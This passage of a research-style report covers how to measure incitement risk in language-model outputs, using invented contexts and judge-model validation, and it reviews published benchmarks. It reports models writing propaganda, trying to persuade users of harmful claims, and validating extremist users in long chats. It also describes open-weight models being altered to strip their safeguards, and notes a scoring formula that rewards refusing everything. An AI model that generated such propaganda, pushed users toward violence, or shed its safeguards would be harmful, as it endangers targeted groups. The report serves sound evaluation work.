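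Reliable weights are also hard to find. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025, shortly before the July incident. About 80% of the requests were replies in existing threads, which is a strong reason to test a public chatbot with threads attached. Only 0.4% were attempts at harassment, and the median reply was seen 44 times and got no likes. A test weighted by these figures would have given very little importance to hostile users and wide audiences, both of which mattered in July.

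The median also does not show how unequal the attention is. In Migliarini and colleagues' data, Grok's replies received 38.8 likes on average. That average and the median come from different samples and are not directly comparable, but the gap between them suggests that a few replies reach far more people than the rest. There is no such public record for private chatbots. Migliarini and colleagues argue that data from private chats cannot stand in for data on public use, because people behave differently in front of an audience.

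A stated context is the best basis for a score, because anyone can see what it assumes. The worst-case approach is more useful for choosing which contexts to state, and usage figures are more useful for deciding how much a bad result matters. If testers use those figures to average the results, they should also publish the score for each context, so that readers can still see the militia's score of 9.

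### Fixed categories and local meaning

Stating a context does not help much if the categories for judging the text don't fit the place. Udupa and Pohjonen (2019), in *Extreme Speech and Global Digital Cultures*, argue that the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable speech is not easily defined. People keep redrawing it, and those in power can use the label "hate speech" against their critics. Udupa and Pohjonen prefer the term "extreme speech" and want researchers to start from what online abuse means to the people who take part in it, rather than from moral concepts brought in from outside. They argue that researchers need to study each place closely to establish whether such speech leads to violence there.

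Their main target is hate speech, but the objection applies equally to a rubric based on Benesch's hallmarks. A coder on the Umati project marked the sentence "I hate Raila", about the presidential candidate Raila Odinga, as dangerous. Benesch disagreed because it attacked one man, not a group. The coder replied that in Kenya at that time, anyone who said this was also saying that they hated the Luo, Odinga's ethnic group. In South Sudan, the name of the phone company MTN became a slur against Dinka people because others took its slogan, "Everywhere you go", as a reference to the claim that Dinka had invaded their land. An outsider writing a rubric would be unlikely to think of either meaning.

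But a test with no fixed categories could not be repeated. If evaluators worked out new categories in every country, they could not tell whether a model's score had risen because the model had become more dangerous or because the categories had changed. Comparing two models would be just as difficult. Udupa and Pohjonen do not ask evaluators to give up fixed categories, since they say they want to complement existing concepts rather than abandon them.

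The Umati project found a reasonable compromise between fixed questions and local judgment. Its coders worked in six languages and all answered the same questions, including how inflammatory the text was on a scale of 1 to 3, but they could use local knowledge to answer them. They brought difficult cases to regular meetings. An evaluation of language models could similarly fix the questions and leave the answers to people who know the place. Its rulings would need a date as well as a location, because "I hate Raila" might mean something different at the next election.

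## How can the criteria be turned into a test with scores?

Turning Benesch's criteria into scores takes six steps: defining the concept, writing criteria for it, choosing requests and stated contexts, collecting the model's outputs, rating them, and checking the ratings. The definition is the easiest step to skip. If a developer skips it and just counts how often a judge model answers yes when asked whether an output "could incite violence", nobody can say what the count measures, because the definition behind the answers was never written down.

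### From a broad concept to a definition

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a problem of social-science measurement. Social scientists have long measured things such as democracy and ideology, which nobody can observe directly and whose meaning people dispute. Incitement is a concept of the same kind. Wallach and colleagues separate four levels:

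1. The *background concept* is everything people mean by a term. For incitement, that includes the genocide offence, the Rabat test, Benesch's definition and everyday usage.
2. The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, tied to things a rater can observe.
3. The *instruments* are the guidelines, judge prompts and scoring rules that apply the definition.
4. The *measurements* are the scores.

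Systematization turns the background concept into an explicit definition. A Velmari community leader can then object, without reading any code, that the definition leaves out rumours of an attack. If the definition stays implicit, a low score could mean that the model is safe, that the definition is too narrow or that the judge misapplied it. Wallach and colleagues give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotypes. In both, paid online workers had to decide for themselves what a stereotype was, including whether a true generalisation could be one.

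*AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* proposes a standard format for such definitions, called a *concept specification*. It is a set of sentence patterns with blanks. Each pattern comes with the values that can fill its blanks, definitions of its key terms, and the theories that justify including it. The researchers had a language model draft specifications for hate-based rhetoric both with a single prompt and with several AI agents that surveyed the literature, simulated a discussion among eleven experts, and revised their drafts.

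The agents' version includes a pattern for calls to action that demand or predict harm against a target group. It lists Benesch's framework as the pattern's primary theory and Article 20(2) as a related one.

| Blank | Values that can fill it |
|---|---|
| Call for action | Explicit command; policy proposal; threat; prediction of harm as inevitable or deserved |
| Type of harm | Physical violence; genocide or extermination; forced removal; denial of rights; segregation |
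| Target group | Nine kinds, including race or ethnicity, religion, and nationality or migration status |

This pattern would still miss the radio warning about the Velmari, which predicts harm by them rather than against them. Two other patterns in the same specification fit the warning better. One covers texts that portray a group as an existential threat. The other covers claims that one group is the victim of another and should defend itself, for example through vigilantism, though a rater would have to decide whether "be ready" is a call to self-defence. The word "predicting" could also cause the test to wrongly flag a human rights organisation that warned of an inevitable massacre of the Velmari in order to prevent it.

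The expert who reviewed the hate-rhetoric specifications gave both AI versions the lowest score for clarity, 1 out of 5. Their definitions did not always match their lists of values. For instance, migration status appeared in the list of target groups but not in the definition of a target group. Another entry defined race and ethnicity as references to groups by race and ethnicity. A specification that the researchers had adapted by hand from an existing coding manual also scored 1, so the result does not show that people write clearer specifications. The scores also come from only one expert, who was a co-author. Still, two raters applying definitions like these could easily disagree, and the study did not test how well people could use them. An AI draft may save time in listing the forms that incitement can take, but someone has to decide what each definition covers before anyone rates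 a text.

### What an utterance does

The patterns come from *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025). Speech-act theory treats speaking as a way of doing things, and separates the words of an utterance from its purpose and its effects. "Can you pass the salt?" is worded as a question, but its purpose is to make a request, and its effect may be that someone passes the salt. In the valley, the militia's coded line is worded as farming advice, but its purpose is to call for killing, and its effect depends on what the listeners do.

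The theory sorts purposes into five classes. All the examples here are invented.

| Class | What it does | Example from the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | States that something is so | A claim that the Velmari are storing weapons |
| Directive | Tells listeners to do something | A request that households be ready |
| Commissive | Commits the speaker to a future act | A promise to protect anyone who takes part |
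| Expressive | Conveys an attitude | Pride in what the valley's sons did last year |
| Declaration | Changes someone's status by being said | A council's announcement that Velmari land titles are void |

A rater who looked only for directives would miss four of these. Other definitions may not clearly cover directives at all. Corvi and colleagues discuss FairPrism, a dataset of AI-generated text that human raters had labelled as stereotyping or demeaning. Its raters disagreed a good deal about the sentence "Keep your daughters locked up!" Corvi and colleagues point out that this is a directive, which FairPrism's definitions did not clearly cover.

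Corvi and colleagues define the purpose of a language model's utterance by what human listeners take it to be doing. The Rwanda tribunal read coded appeals in much the same way. Speech-act theorists often go by the speaker's intention instead, which is awkward when the speaker is a language model. Under Corvi and colleagues' approach, a rater needs to know how people in the valley would understand the text but does not have to attribute intentions to the model.

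Corvi and colleagues note that one effect of demeaning speech, driving people out of public debate, cannot be measured from a system's outputs alone and probably requires studies of how people behave over time. The same is true of violence, because raters can identify a call to kill in a text but can only estimate whether anyone would act on it.

### Writing the criteria

A usable criterion states what counts and, just as importantly, which similar texts do not. An invented criterion for accusation in a mirror might read: *the text presents it as true that the target group, as a group, is about to attack the audience.*

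| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| A calm official warning that the Velmari will attack | A report of a bombing that blames one Velmari gunman |
| A rumour put as a question, asking why the Velmari are buying rifles | An article that quotes the rumour and shows it to be false |
| A history of the valley that concludes that the Velmari always strike at harvest | A warning about a named armed unit that makes no claim about other Velmari |

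Raters would try this wording on a few dozen texts, discuss the ones they disagreed on, and revise it. The wording also depends on who will use it, since a judge model might need an explanation of the local term for killing that a farmer from the valley would not.

Asking how strongly a text shows a feature causes more trouble than asking whether it shows it at all. Corvi and colleagues criticise FairPrism for asking whether a text was "somewhat" or "very" demeaning, which left raters to decide for themselves what the difference was. Kenya's Umati project had a similar problem. iHub's *Building an Intelligent Umati Monitor* (2015) reports that several calls to evict people by force ended up in the mildest category, "offensive speech", although the project's own rules put every such call in the most dangerous one. Staff had to go through the data again. A test can avoid some of these problems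 by asking yes-or-no questions about what the text does, and asking for a rating only of how dangerous the text would be in the stated context.

Testers can borrow from existing checklists, but most serve a different purpose. The Council of Europe's *Toolkit for analysing a case of hate speech* divides the six Rabat parts into 30 smaller criteria, most with answers ranked by severity. Its scale for speakers rises from regular citizens through political figures, influencers and educators to public servants, partly because public servants have a duty not to discriminate. The history teacher would therefore rank above the militia spokesman, which makes some sense for judging blame but not danger. The toolkit also covers the effects of the speech, which nobody can assess for an unpublished text.

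UNHCR's *Hate speech severity assessment* is more useful for writing stated contexts. Its questions cover whether an election is coming, how the media report on the target group, and whether anyone is challenging the hate speech.

### Choosing requests and collecting outputs

Social scientists often measure a fixed set of documents, such as a parliament's speeches, but a language model's outputs aren't fixed. Testers therefore have to decide which requests they want to draw conclusions about and how to sample them. For incitement, they need separate samples for ghostwriting, private conversations and public threads. Each sample should include ordinary requests as well as hostile ones, because a model may bring up a threat from the Velmari without being asked.

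A model can give different answers to the same request, so testers should collect several. They should record refusals separately instead of scoring them as zero. Otherwise, a refusal would get the same score as a careful lesson plan, which also contains no incitement but helps the teacher who asked for it.

Testers should choose the context they give the model independently of the context they give the raters. A militia spokesman can pose as a history teacher to get a model to write an announcement. A tester could therefore request the announcement as a teacher would, then ask raters how dangerous it would be if the militia broadcast it. The raters should not see the original request, since its harmless purpose might make the text look harmless.

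Forty requests with five outputs each give 200 texts per model, and rating each text in 16 contexts takes 3,200 judgments. Regional experts could rate a random sample of 25 texts, which takes 400 judgments per expert, and a judge model could rate the rest. This is only worth doing if context affects the judge model's ratings in roughly the way it affects the experts'.

### One text in sixteen contexts

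The following example is invented. The text is the original radio warning about the Velmari, without the coded line. The tester never changes a word of it, but varies four facts about how it reaches people:

- Speaker: an unknown resident, or the spokesman of the region's strongest militia.
- Audience: a coastal town where no Velmari live, or valley farmers in a land dispute with them.
- Setting: a quiet year, or a month after deadly clashes elsewhere in the country.
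- Medium: a leaflet, or the most trusted local radio station.

Two levels of each give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 contexts. Suppose that a panel of regional experts rates the danger of each from 0 to 10, with these averages:

| Audience and setting | Resident, leaflet | Resident, radio | Spokesman, leaflet | Spokesman, radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast, quiet year | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Coast, after clashes | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
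| Valley, quiet year | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Valley, after clashes | 4.0 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 9.2 |

For each factor, eight pairs of contexts differ only in that factor, so the tester can see how much it matters to the experts. Moving from the coast to the valley adds 4.1 points on average. The clashes add 2.2, the spokesman 1.7 and the radio 1.2.

A judge model that gave all 16 contexts a 7 would be ignoring the context. Less obvious failures show up when the tester compares the judge's ranking with the experts'. Sixteen contexts make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, the tester checks whether the judge and the experts agree on which context is more dangerous, and calculates a rank correlation known as Kendall's tau:

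τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ 120

A perfect match gives 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and a judge whose scores never vary gets 0.

| Invented judge | Same order | Opposite order | Judge gives a tie | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everything a 7 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 0 |
| Gives the resident a 4 and the spokesman an 8 | 43 | 21 | 56 | 0.18 |
| Starts at 1 and adds 2 for each factor at its riskier level | 87 | 6 | 27 | 0.68 |

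The judge that adds points does fairly well, but in all six reversed pairs it ranks a coastal context above a valley one because more of the coastal context's other factors are at their riskier level. It treats the audience as one factor among four, while the experts agree with Benesch that little can happen without a susceptible audience. The tester could add this to the judge's instructions and run the comparison again on new texts.

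The tester should also compare the scores themselves, because τ compares only rankings, and a judge that scored every context two points too low would still have a perfect τ. The tester should then run a harmless text, such as a weather forecast, through the same 16 contexts. If its score rises when the militia reads it, the judge is rating the militia rather than the text. The tester should also calculate τ between individual experts, because a judge can hardly be expected to match a panel whose members rank the contexts differently.

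Researchers have already used simpler versions of this design. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) compares models' toxicity scores with and without information about the author's identity, because that identity can determine whether a slur is an attack or a term of solidarity. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) compares a bare instruction to a judge model with one that adds category definitions and the assumption that the author belongs to the group concerned. Because the definitions and the assumed author change together, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of either. The 16 contexts can separate the effects of the four factors because they include every combination once.

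### Do the raters agree?

Human raters need local knowledge, attention checks and some protection from distress. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), three native or near-native speakers from each language–country group independently labelled every post. The researchers hid four known positive examples in each batch of 2,500 posts, and raters who missed them had to redo the batch. The annotators for *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) were warned about the content, could skip anything distressing and had access to mental health support.

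The percentage of outputs on which two raters agree can be misleading when most outputs are harmless. Suppose that two raters each assess the same 100 outputs:

| | Second rater flags | Second rater clears |
|---|---|---|
| First rater flags | 8 | 5 |
| First rater clears | 5 | 82 |

They agree on 90 of the 100. But each flags 13 and clears 87, so they would often agree even if they flagged outputs at random. They would both flag an output 0.13 × 0.13 = 1.7% of the time and both clear one 0.87 × 0.87 = 75.7% of the time, which makes 77.4% agreement by chance. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining room for agreement they actually filled:

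κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ = (0.90 − 0.774) ÷ (1 − 0.774), or about 0.56, which researchers usually call moderate agreement. A second rater who cleared every output would still agree with the first on 87 of them, but kappa would be 0.

Kappa also depends on how common the flagged texts are. If the two raters had both flagged 45 outputs, both cleared 45 and disagreed on the other 10, with each rater flagging 5 of them, they would again agree on 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. This makes it hard to compare two tests by kappa alone when their shares of dangerous texts differ. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) reports raw agreement, kappa and Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the table above, AC1 would be about 0.87. Publishing the four counts is better, because readers can then calculate whichever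 measure they prefer.

### Can a judge model stand in for the experts?

The closest published evidence on sensitive conversations comes from mental health. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compares three judge models' ratings with a human consensus on chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis. Overall agreement (kappa) was 0.75 for Gemini, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi. On individual criteria, such as whether a reply validated a delusion, kappa ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. A judge with adequate overall agreement can therefore still be poor at assessing the most important criterion.

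A judge model's measured agreement with humans also depends heavily on which human ratings it is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) finds a median agreement of 83% between judges and experts across 13 studies. In one study, though, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. An incitement test that counted a match with any one regional expert as a success would overstate how well its judge agrees with the experts as a group.

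Agreement between judge models is even weaker evidence. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* reports kappas of 0.59 to 0.68 between two models that labeled the same posts using its hate-rhetoric specifications. That shows the labels are fairly stable, or *reliable*, but not that they are correct, or *valid*, because both models might have learned the same mistaken idea of hate speech. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, all four judge models were more lenient than the stricter of the clinicians. Four judge models might also agree that a Velmari proverb was harmless because none of them knew what it meant in the valley.

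A judge can also give the same output different scores. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on rating the quality of chatbot answers and found that their scores changed between runs and bunched near the top of the scale. If danger scores bunched in the same way, many of the 16 contexts would tie. Testers can run each judgment several times, average the scores and report how much they varied.

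Experts can reasonably disagree about a rating. One might rate the warning on the coast as harmless and another as mildly dangerous, and forcing each to pick one rating hides the fact that both are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) finds that when several ratings can be correct, common validation methods can select a judge that performs 34% worse than one chosen by a method that accounts for this. One remedy is to let the experts mark every rating they consider reasonable, and count the judge as wrong only when its rating is not among them.

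### One score or a profile?

A test with several criteria needs a rule for combining them, and the rule can undo careful work on context. Umati had one of the few explicit rules. A formula combined its coders' ratings for inflammatory content and the speaker's influence, and sorted each statement into one of three categories:

| How inflammatory | Little influence | Some influence | A lot of influence |
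|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offensive | Offensive | Moderately dangerous |
| 2 | Moderately dangerous | Moderately dangerous | Extremely dangerous |
| 3 | Extremely dangerous | Extremely dangerous | Extremely dangerous |

Umati required a content score of 3 for any suggestion that another group seriously threatened the audience. Under this rule, the Velmari warning would be rated "extremely dangerous" in all 16 contexts, even on an unknown resident's leaflet on the coast. This was a sensible precaution for Umati because it forwarded urgent cases to an election-monitoring network. In an evaluation with stated contexts, however, the rule would discard most of what the experts contributed.

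Wallach and colleagues suggest counting the demeaning patterns in an output and adding the counts. This makes sense for measuring the amount of demeaning text, but an incitement test that added up criteria this way would score a page with ten mild insults above a one-line order to attack.

A *profile* reports a separate score for each criterion. Two models could both average 4 out of 10 even though one writes crude comparisons of people to vermin and the other writes polite, plausible warnings of an attack. Their developers have different problems to fix, and an ordinary toxicity filter would probably catch only the crude text. A profile also lets readers discount a criterion on which the judge and the experts rarely agree.

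A developer deciding whether to release a model has to weigh the factors against each other. If the test reports only a profile of scores, readers must each decide how to weigh them. It is better to publish the profile with a rule for combining the scores, fixed before the results are known. The rule might follow Benesch and rate an output as highly dangerous only if it had both inflammatory content and a susceptible audience.

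### Validating the test without causing the harm

Nobody can validate the test by releasing texts and seeing which lead to violence. Benesch acknowledges in iHub's *Umati* (2013) that the effect of speech usually "cannot be measured even in retrospect". Wallach and colleagues list several other kinds of evidence for validity, and most of them are available for this test.

Experts and members of the target group can check whether the criteria leave out a form of incitement they know. Scores should agree reasonably well with regional experts' rankings and much less well with toxicity scores, because a test that closely tracked toxicity would mostly be measuring rudeness. The 16 contexts test whether the judge rates the warning as more dangerous, as expected, when the speaker is trusted and the audience is frightened. Passing would show that the judge's ratings fit the experts' theory of dangerous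 speech, but the theory could still be wrong.

Evaluators can check the theory against past broadcasts. Given Yanagizawa-Drott's results, a sound test should score RTLM's broadcasts higher than Radio Rwanda's. But experts know what happened, and judge models were probably trained on accounts of it, which could bias their scores. Changing the names and places would help hide the source, but it would also remove the coded words that made some of the broadcasts dangerous. The test would also need hateful speeches that were not followed by a massacre, and historians have had much less reason to collect those.

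Speech that people are already publishing is a better source. Researchers could score it as it appears, without spreading it further, and later compare the scores with records of attacks. The results would be hard to interpret, however. About a quarter of the hate speech that Umati collected between October 2012 and May 2013 called for killing, beating or forcibly evicting people because of their group, yet the election was generally peaceful. iHub concluded that online hate speech alone is not a reliable sign of coming violence. The statements may have been less dangerous than they looked, or they may have raised the risk of violence that then didn't occur, and one election is not enough to tell which. Comparing scores with attacks across hundreds of districts over several years could show whether the scores predict attacks any better than a district's history of violence does.

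Researchers in such a study who saw a call to attack a village that night would have to warn someone. If the warning prevented the attack, the study would wrongly count the call as a false alarm.

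## What have tests of language models found so far?

In tests so far, several popular models have written propaganda about ordinary political subjects, while two leading models of late 2025 refused almost every request to persuade someone to commit serious violence. In longer conversations, most large chatbots challenge hatred of a minority, but some companion chatbots and the chatbot of the fringe platform Gab tend to go along with it. None of these tests measures incitement as a whole, because their scores depend on what a model writes and hardly at all on the speaker or audience.

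### Requests for help with political harm

*SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on 585 harmful political requests. The requests fall into seven categories, including propaganda and war crimes, but there is no separate category for incitement. About half are plain requests, 156 use a past regime or atrocity as a template, and 116 ask for the model's opinion. A classifier labeled whether each answer fulfilled the request. The table shows the share of requests that each model fulfilled in the four categories closest to incitement.

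| Model | Propaganda | Historical revisionism | Human rights violations | War crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 22% | 5% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 20% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 16% | 36% | 17% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 22% | 36% | 8% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 26% | 28% | 9% | 9% |
| DeepSeek LLM (7B) | 31% | 45% | 12% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 59% | 63% | 28% | 30% |

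All eight models fulfilled a larger share of the propaganda requests than of the war-crimes requests. GPT-4o, for example, fulfilled about one in five propaganda requests but only one of the 79 about war crimes. This matters for incitement because the militia's announcement looks like routine political messaging, and safeguards that detect an atrocity when a user names it may miss the speech that prepares people for one.

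The percentages are not very precise, since there are only 74 propaganda requests. The gap between GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash amounts to two of them. Pandey and colleagues also included only requests that had drawn a harmful answer from at least one leading model in a trial run. The benchmark is therefore useful for finding weaknesses, but its results are a poor estimate of how often models fail in everyday use.

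The ordinary version of Mistral 7B complied with 49–63% of requests in categories such as propaganda. The study's abstract gives 97–98% for these categories, but those numbers match a version that the researchers had deliberately altered to weaken its safeguards. The ordinary version's published "combined" score of 27.7% is also misleading, because it is lower than the score in every category and so cannot be an average of them.

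Mistral 7B is an *open-weight* model, which means anyone can download and change it. After the same kind of alteration, all five open-weight models in the experiment fulfilled 89–97% of the propaganda requests. A militia with some technical help could therefore avoid most refusals by running an altered model itself.

Even the propaganda category only partly overlaps with incitement. It includes a request for posters that equate dissent with treason, which fits Benesch's hallmark of questioning loyalty, but also one for adverts that discourage voting, which have little to do with mass violence. The war-crimes category includes a question about which of two ways of attacking a city is more inhumane, which a model could answer honestly without helping anyone commit a crime. Pandey and colleagues left out requests that could be either innocent or malicious, so they would have excluded the history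 teacher's request for a Velmari announcement.

A few of the requests name an audience or a medium, such as disaffected young men on social media. But the classifier checks only whether the model complied with the request, not whether the text would influence the named audience or how likely violence would be.

Pandey and colleagues also report that models were especially likely to comply with requests about Latin America, the United States and the United Kingdom. This is weak evidence, because each country appears in the benchmark only about five times on average. All the requests are in English, and they acknowledge that sub-Saharan Africa is underrepresented.

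### Antisemitic requests to open models

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, concentrated on models that anyone can download. ADL's *The Safety Divide* describes how its researchers put ten antisemitic or dangerous requests to 17 such models, ten times each, and collected 1,700 responses. They then gave each model a "guardrail score":

score = W_R × refusal rate + W_E × (1 − evasion rate) + (1 − W_R − W_E) × (1 − harmful content rate)

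An evasion here is an answer that supplies the harmful material with a disclaimer. The weights W_R and W_E varied between requests, and W_R was highest for requests that ADL thought a model should always refuse. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored highest, with 84 out of 100, and Google's Gemma 3 scored lowest, with 57.

Under the formula, a refusal can score far higher than a good answer. If W_R is 0.5 and W_E is 0.2, a model that refuses everything scores 1. A model that always explains carefully why an antisemitic claim is false has no refusals, evasions or harmful content, so it scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. ADL's software looked for harmful content by searching for words such as "kill" and "bomb", so a model that wrote fluent antisemitic propaganda without any of the listed words could also score 0.5, unless a human reviewer noticed.

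ADL acknowledges that its method can lose context and can overrate a model that refuses too much. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b scored 0.99, partly because it refused nearly everything, and ADL left it out of most of the results. ADL also tested two of OpenAI's closed models for comparison, and GPT-5 scored 0.75 while the older GPT-4o scored 0.94. One likely reason is that OpenAI designed GPT-5 to give partial or general answers where GPT-4o would refuse. ADL counted harmful content in 26% of GPT-5's responses and in none of GPT-4o's, but its keyword search can also flag an answer that uses the word "racist" to criticise a stereotype. These scores are not good evidence that GPT-5 is more dangerous than GPT-4o.

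The two requests that most often produced harmful content were about weapons and targets, which concern attack planning rather than incitement. The open models gave harmful answers 68% of the time to a question about untraceable guns and silencers. They did so 44% of the time when asked for the synagogues in an Ohio city and the nearest gun shops, although most of the information was wrong.

The findings on speech are less clear. A request for Holocaust denial produced harmful material in 14% of responses. None of the open models refused a request about an antisemitic trope of global conspiracy. This trope is closer to incitement than Holocaust denial is, because such theories present Jews as a hidden threat. But ADL accepts that a model can answer some such requests safely by steering the user away from hate, so the lack of refusals does not show how harmful the answers were. The researchers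 used one wording for each request and did not rate audience, medium or likelihood.

### Propaganda articles

Counting refusals also doesn't measure how a model tries to persuade once it complies. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) asked three models to write propaganda based on the main claims of 1,000 news articles, on subjects such as Brexit and Saudi oil production. They also asked for neutral articles, then classified the results with a detector they had trained on news articles.

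| Model | Articles classed as propaganda when they asked for propaganda | Articles classed as propaganda when they asked for a neutral text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99% | 0% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 99% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 77% | 14.4% |

OpenAI's GPT-4, o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to write the propaganda. GPT-4o was less cautious than the older GPT-4, so a company's newer models are not always more cautious.

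This detector seems reliable. Three people independently checked 200 of Llama's articles, and their agreement with the detector (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.86 to 0.97.

Jose and colleagues used another detector to count rhetorical techniques. Appeals to fear were about four times as common in GPT-4o's output as in human propaganda, and about twice as common in Mistral's. GPT-4o, Mistral and Llama all produced more "flag-waving" (appeals to national or group pride) than people did, but Llama and Mistral produced less name-calling. Much of this propaganda therefore relied more on fear and group pride than on insults. Toxicity classifiers and lists of animal words tend to miss this kind of text.

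The technique counts are less reliable than the overall classification. The detector processes one sentence at a time, sometimes labels a factual report of an earthquake as an appeal to fear, and can count an insult that an article only quotes. These techniques also differ from Benesch's hallmarks. For example, one of the model-written texts uses loaded language about the poisonous effects of plastic bottles. Jose and colleagues did not measure whether an appeal to fear was about a group of people, or whether its audience might act on it.

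They also tried to train Llama 3.1 to stop writing propaganda, using neutral articles as examples. With the best of three training methods, the share of its output that was propaganda fell from 77% to 10%, and the average number of techniques per article fell from 24.1 to 1.8. Instructing a model to be factual was far less effective, and GPT-4o still wrote propaganda 99% of the time with such an instruction. Developers can evidently reduce this behaviour a great deal through training. However, someone else could probably reverse the training of an open-weight model, given how easily Pandey and colleagues weakened the safeguards of five such models.

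### Attempts to talk someone into violence

In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would try to persuade a user to accept a harmful claim. This is closer to the legal idea of incitement than writing a one-sided article about Brexit, which does not urge anyone to hurt people. Their organisation, FAR.AI, had released the benchmark in August 2025. Its topics range from whether cake is better than pie to terrorist recruitment, torture and mass murder.

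In the original tests, leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic nearly always tried to persuade users of controversial claims and conspiracy theories. They tried less often on clearly harmful topics, but even the lowest rate for any model was about a quarter of cases. In February 2026, Kowal and colleagues published results for three newer models.

| Model | Attempts to persuade on clearly harmful topics |
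|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (older model) | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning | about 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | about 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | near zero |

Users can often choose how much "reasoning", or working-out, a model does before it answers. Kowal and colleagues' headline finding, that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request, holds only at the low reasoning setting. Slightly rewording the instructions also lowered its compliance rate to 75%. Still, all of Gemini's rates were far higher than those of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which stayed near zero at either setting.

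Results for successive versions of Gemini Pro went up and down over the year with no clear trend. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash did better than Gemini 3 Pro, although in an earlier generation the smaller model had done worse. A good result for one version therefore doesn't reliably predict a good result for the same company's next one.

The improvement in GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 may also matter less for incitement than it first appears. On topics such as conspiracy theories, they refused only 15–20% of the time, up from around zero. The story that the Velmari are secretly storing weapons and will attack before the harvest resembles a conspiracy theory more than an open argument for murder. If models treat it that way, even these two would probably argue for it in most cases, though nobody has tested this.

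Kowal and colleagues count attempts at persuasion rather than successes, because they could not ethically try to talk real people into violence. In their published examples, the user has just objected strongly to the claim. This is a sensible way to test how hard a model will push, but such a user is almost the opposite of the audience that matters most for dangerous speech, which already half agrees. The test also uses private conversations with one user, so it cannot show what would happen if the same arguments reached a crowd.

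Kowal and colleagues think Google's own safety report on Gemini 3 Pro supports the same conclusion. Google found that the model was more inclined to manipulate people than earlier models were, but saw no evidence that it was better at doing so. The average odds that it changed someone's belief were about twice those for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the margins of error were so wide that the difference could easily be chance. Kowal and colleagues think Gemini 3 Pro is probably more effective. The data are consistent with that view but too sparse to support it strongly.

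OpenAI has said that its gpt-oss models do about as well as its leading models on internal safety benchmarks. ADL's researchers considered this plausible. Since gpt-oss-20b refused nearly everything they asked, their results show that it is cautious but don't show that it can handle a hateful claim well.

### Conversations with an aggrieved user

Many people who talk to a chatbot about a minority are not asking it for propaganda. They may be angry about something and want to know whether they are right. The study that Dukić and colleagues published in July 2026 covers this situation in the most detail. Two analysts ran 180 conversations with ten chatbots, each with ten exchanges, playing users at three stages:

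- *Priming*: the user is curious or has a grievance but does not hold extremist views.
- *Reinforcement*: the user already holds such views and states them strongly.
- *Behavioural escalation*: the user wants to act on them.

They scored every response from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk), and scored each other's conversations too. A score of 4 or 5 counted as higher-risk.

| Chatbot | Average score | Higher-risk responses, out of 180 |
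|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.1 | 0 |
| Grok | 1.3 | 2 |
| ChatGPT | 1.4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1.4 | 2 |
| Character.ai | 1.6 | 5 |
| Meta AI | 1.8 | 3 |
| Gemini | 1.9 | 14 |
| Replika | 2.2 | 6 |
| Nomi | 2.2 | 22 |
| Arya (Gab) | 4.2 | 162 |

Excluding Arya, 54 of 1,620 responses (one in 30) were higher-risk. But about a fifth of the mainstream chatbots' responses showed what the analysts called *uncritical validation*, in which a chatbot accepts the user's framing without challenging it. Active encouragement of extremist views was rare. The study's tables show 25 cases, although its text says 48. Testing only for encouragement would have missed most of the responses that left a user's hatred unchallenged.

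Grok was among the safest chatbots in these private conversations, which is surprising because it had praised Hitler in public replies on X in July 2025. xAI may have fixed the problem, or Grok may behave differently when there is no hostile thread for it to imitate. The analysts did not test public threads, so the study's results don't show which explanation is right.

The conversations became riskier as they went on. Excluding Arya, the average score rose from 1.6 for the first reply to 2.1 for the tenth. Nomi's score rose the most, by 1.5 points, and in one conversation it went from defending feminism to saying it would no longer do so. Once a mainstream chatbot had validated a user uncritically, there was a 39% chance that its next reply would do the same. A benchmark that scores only one reply would underestimate this risk.

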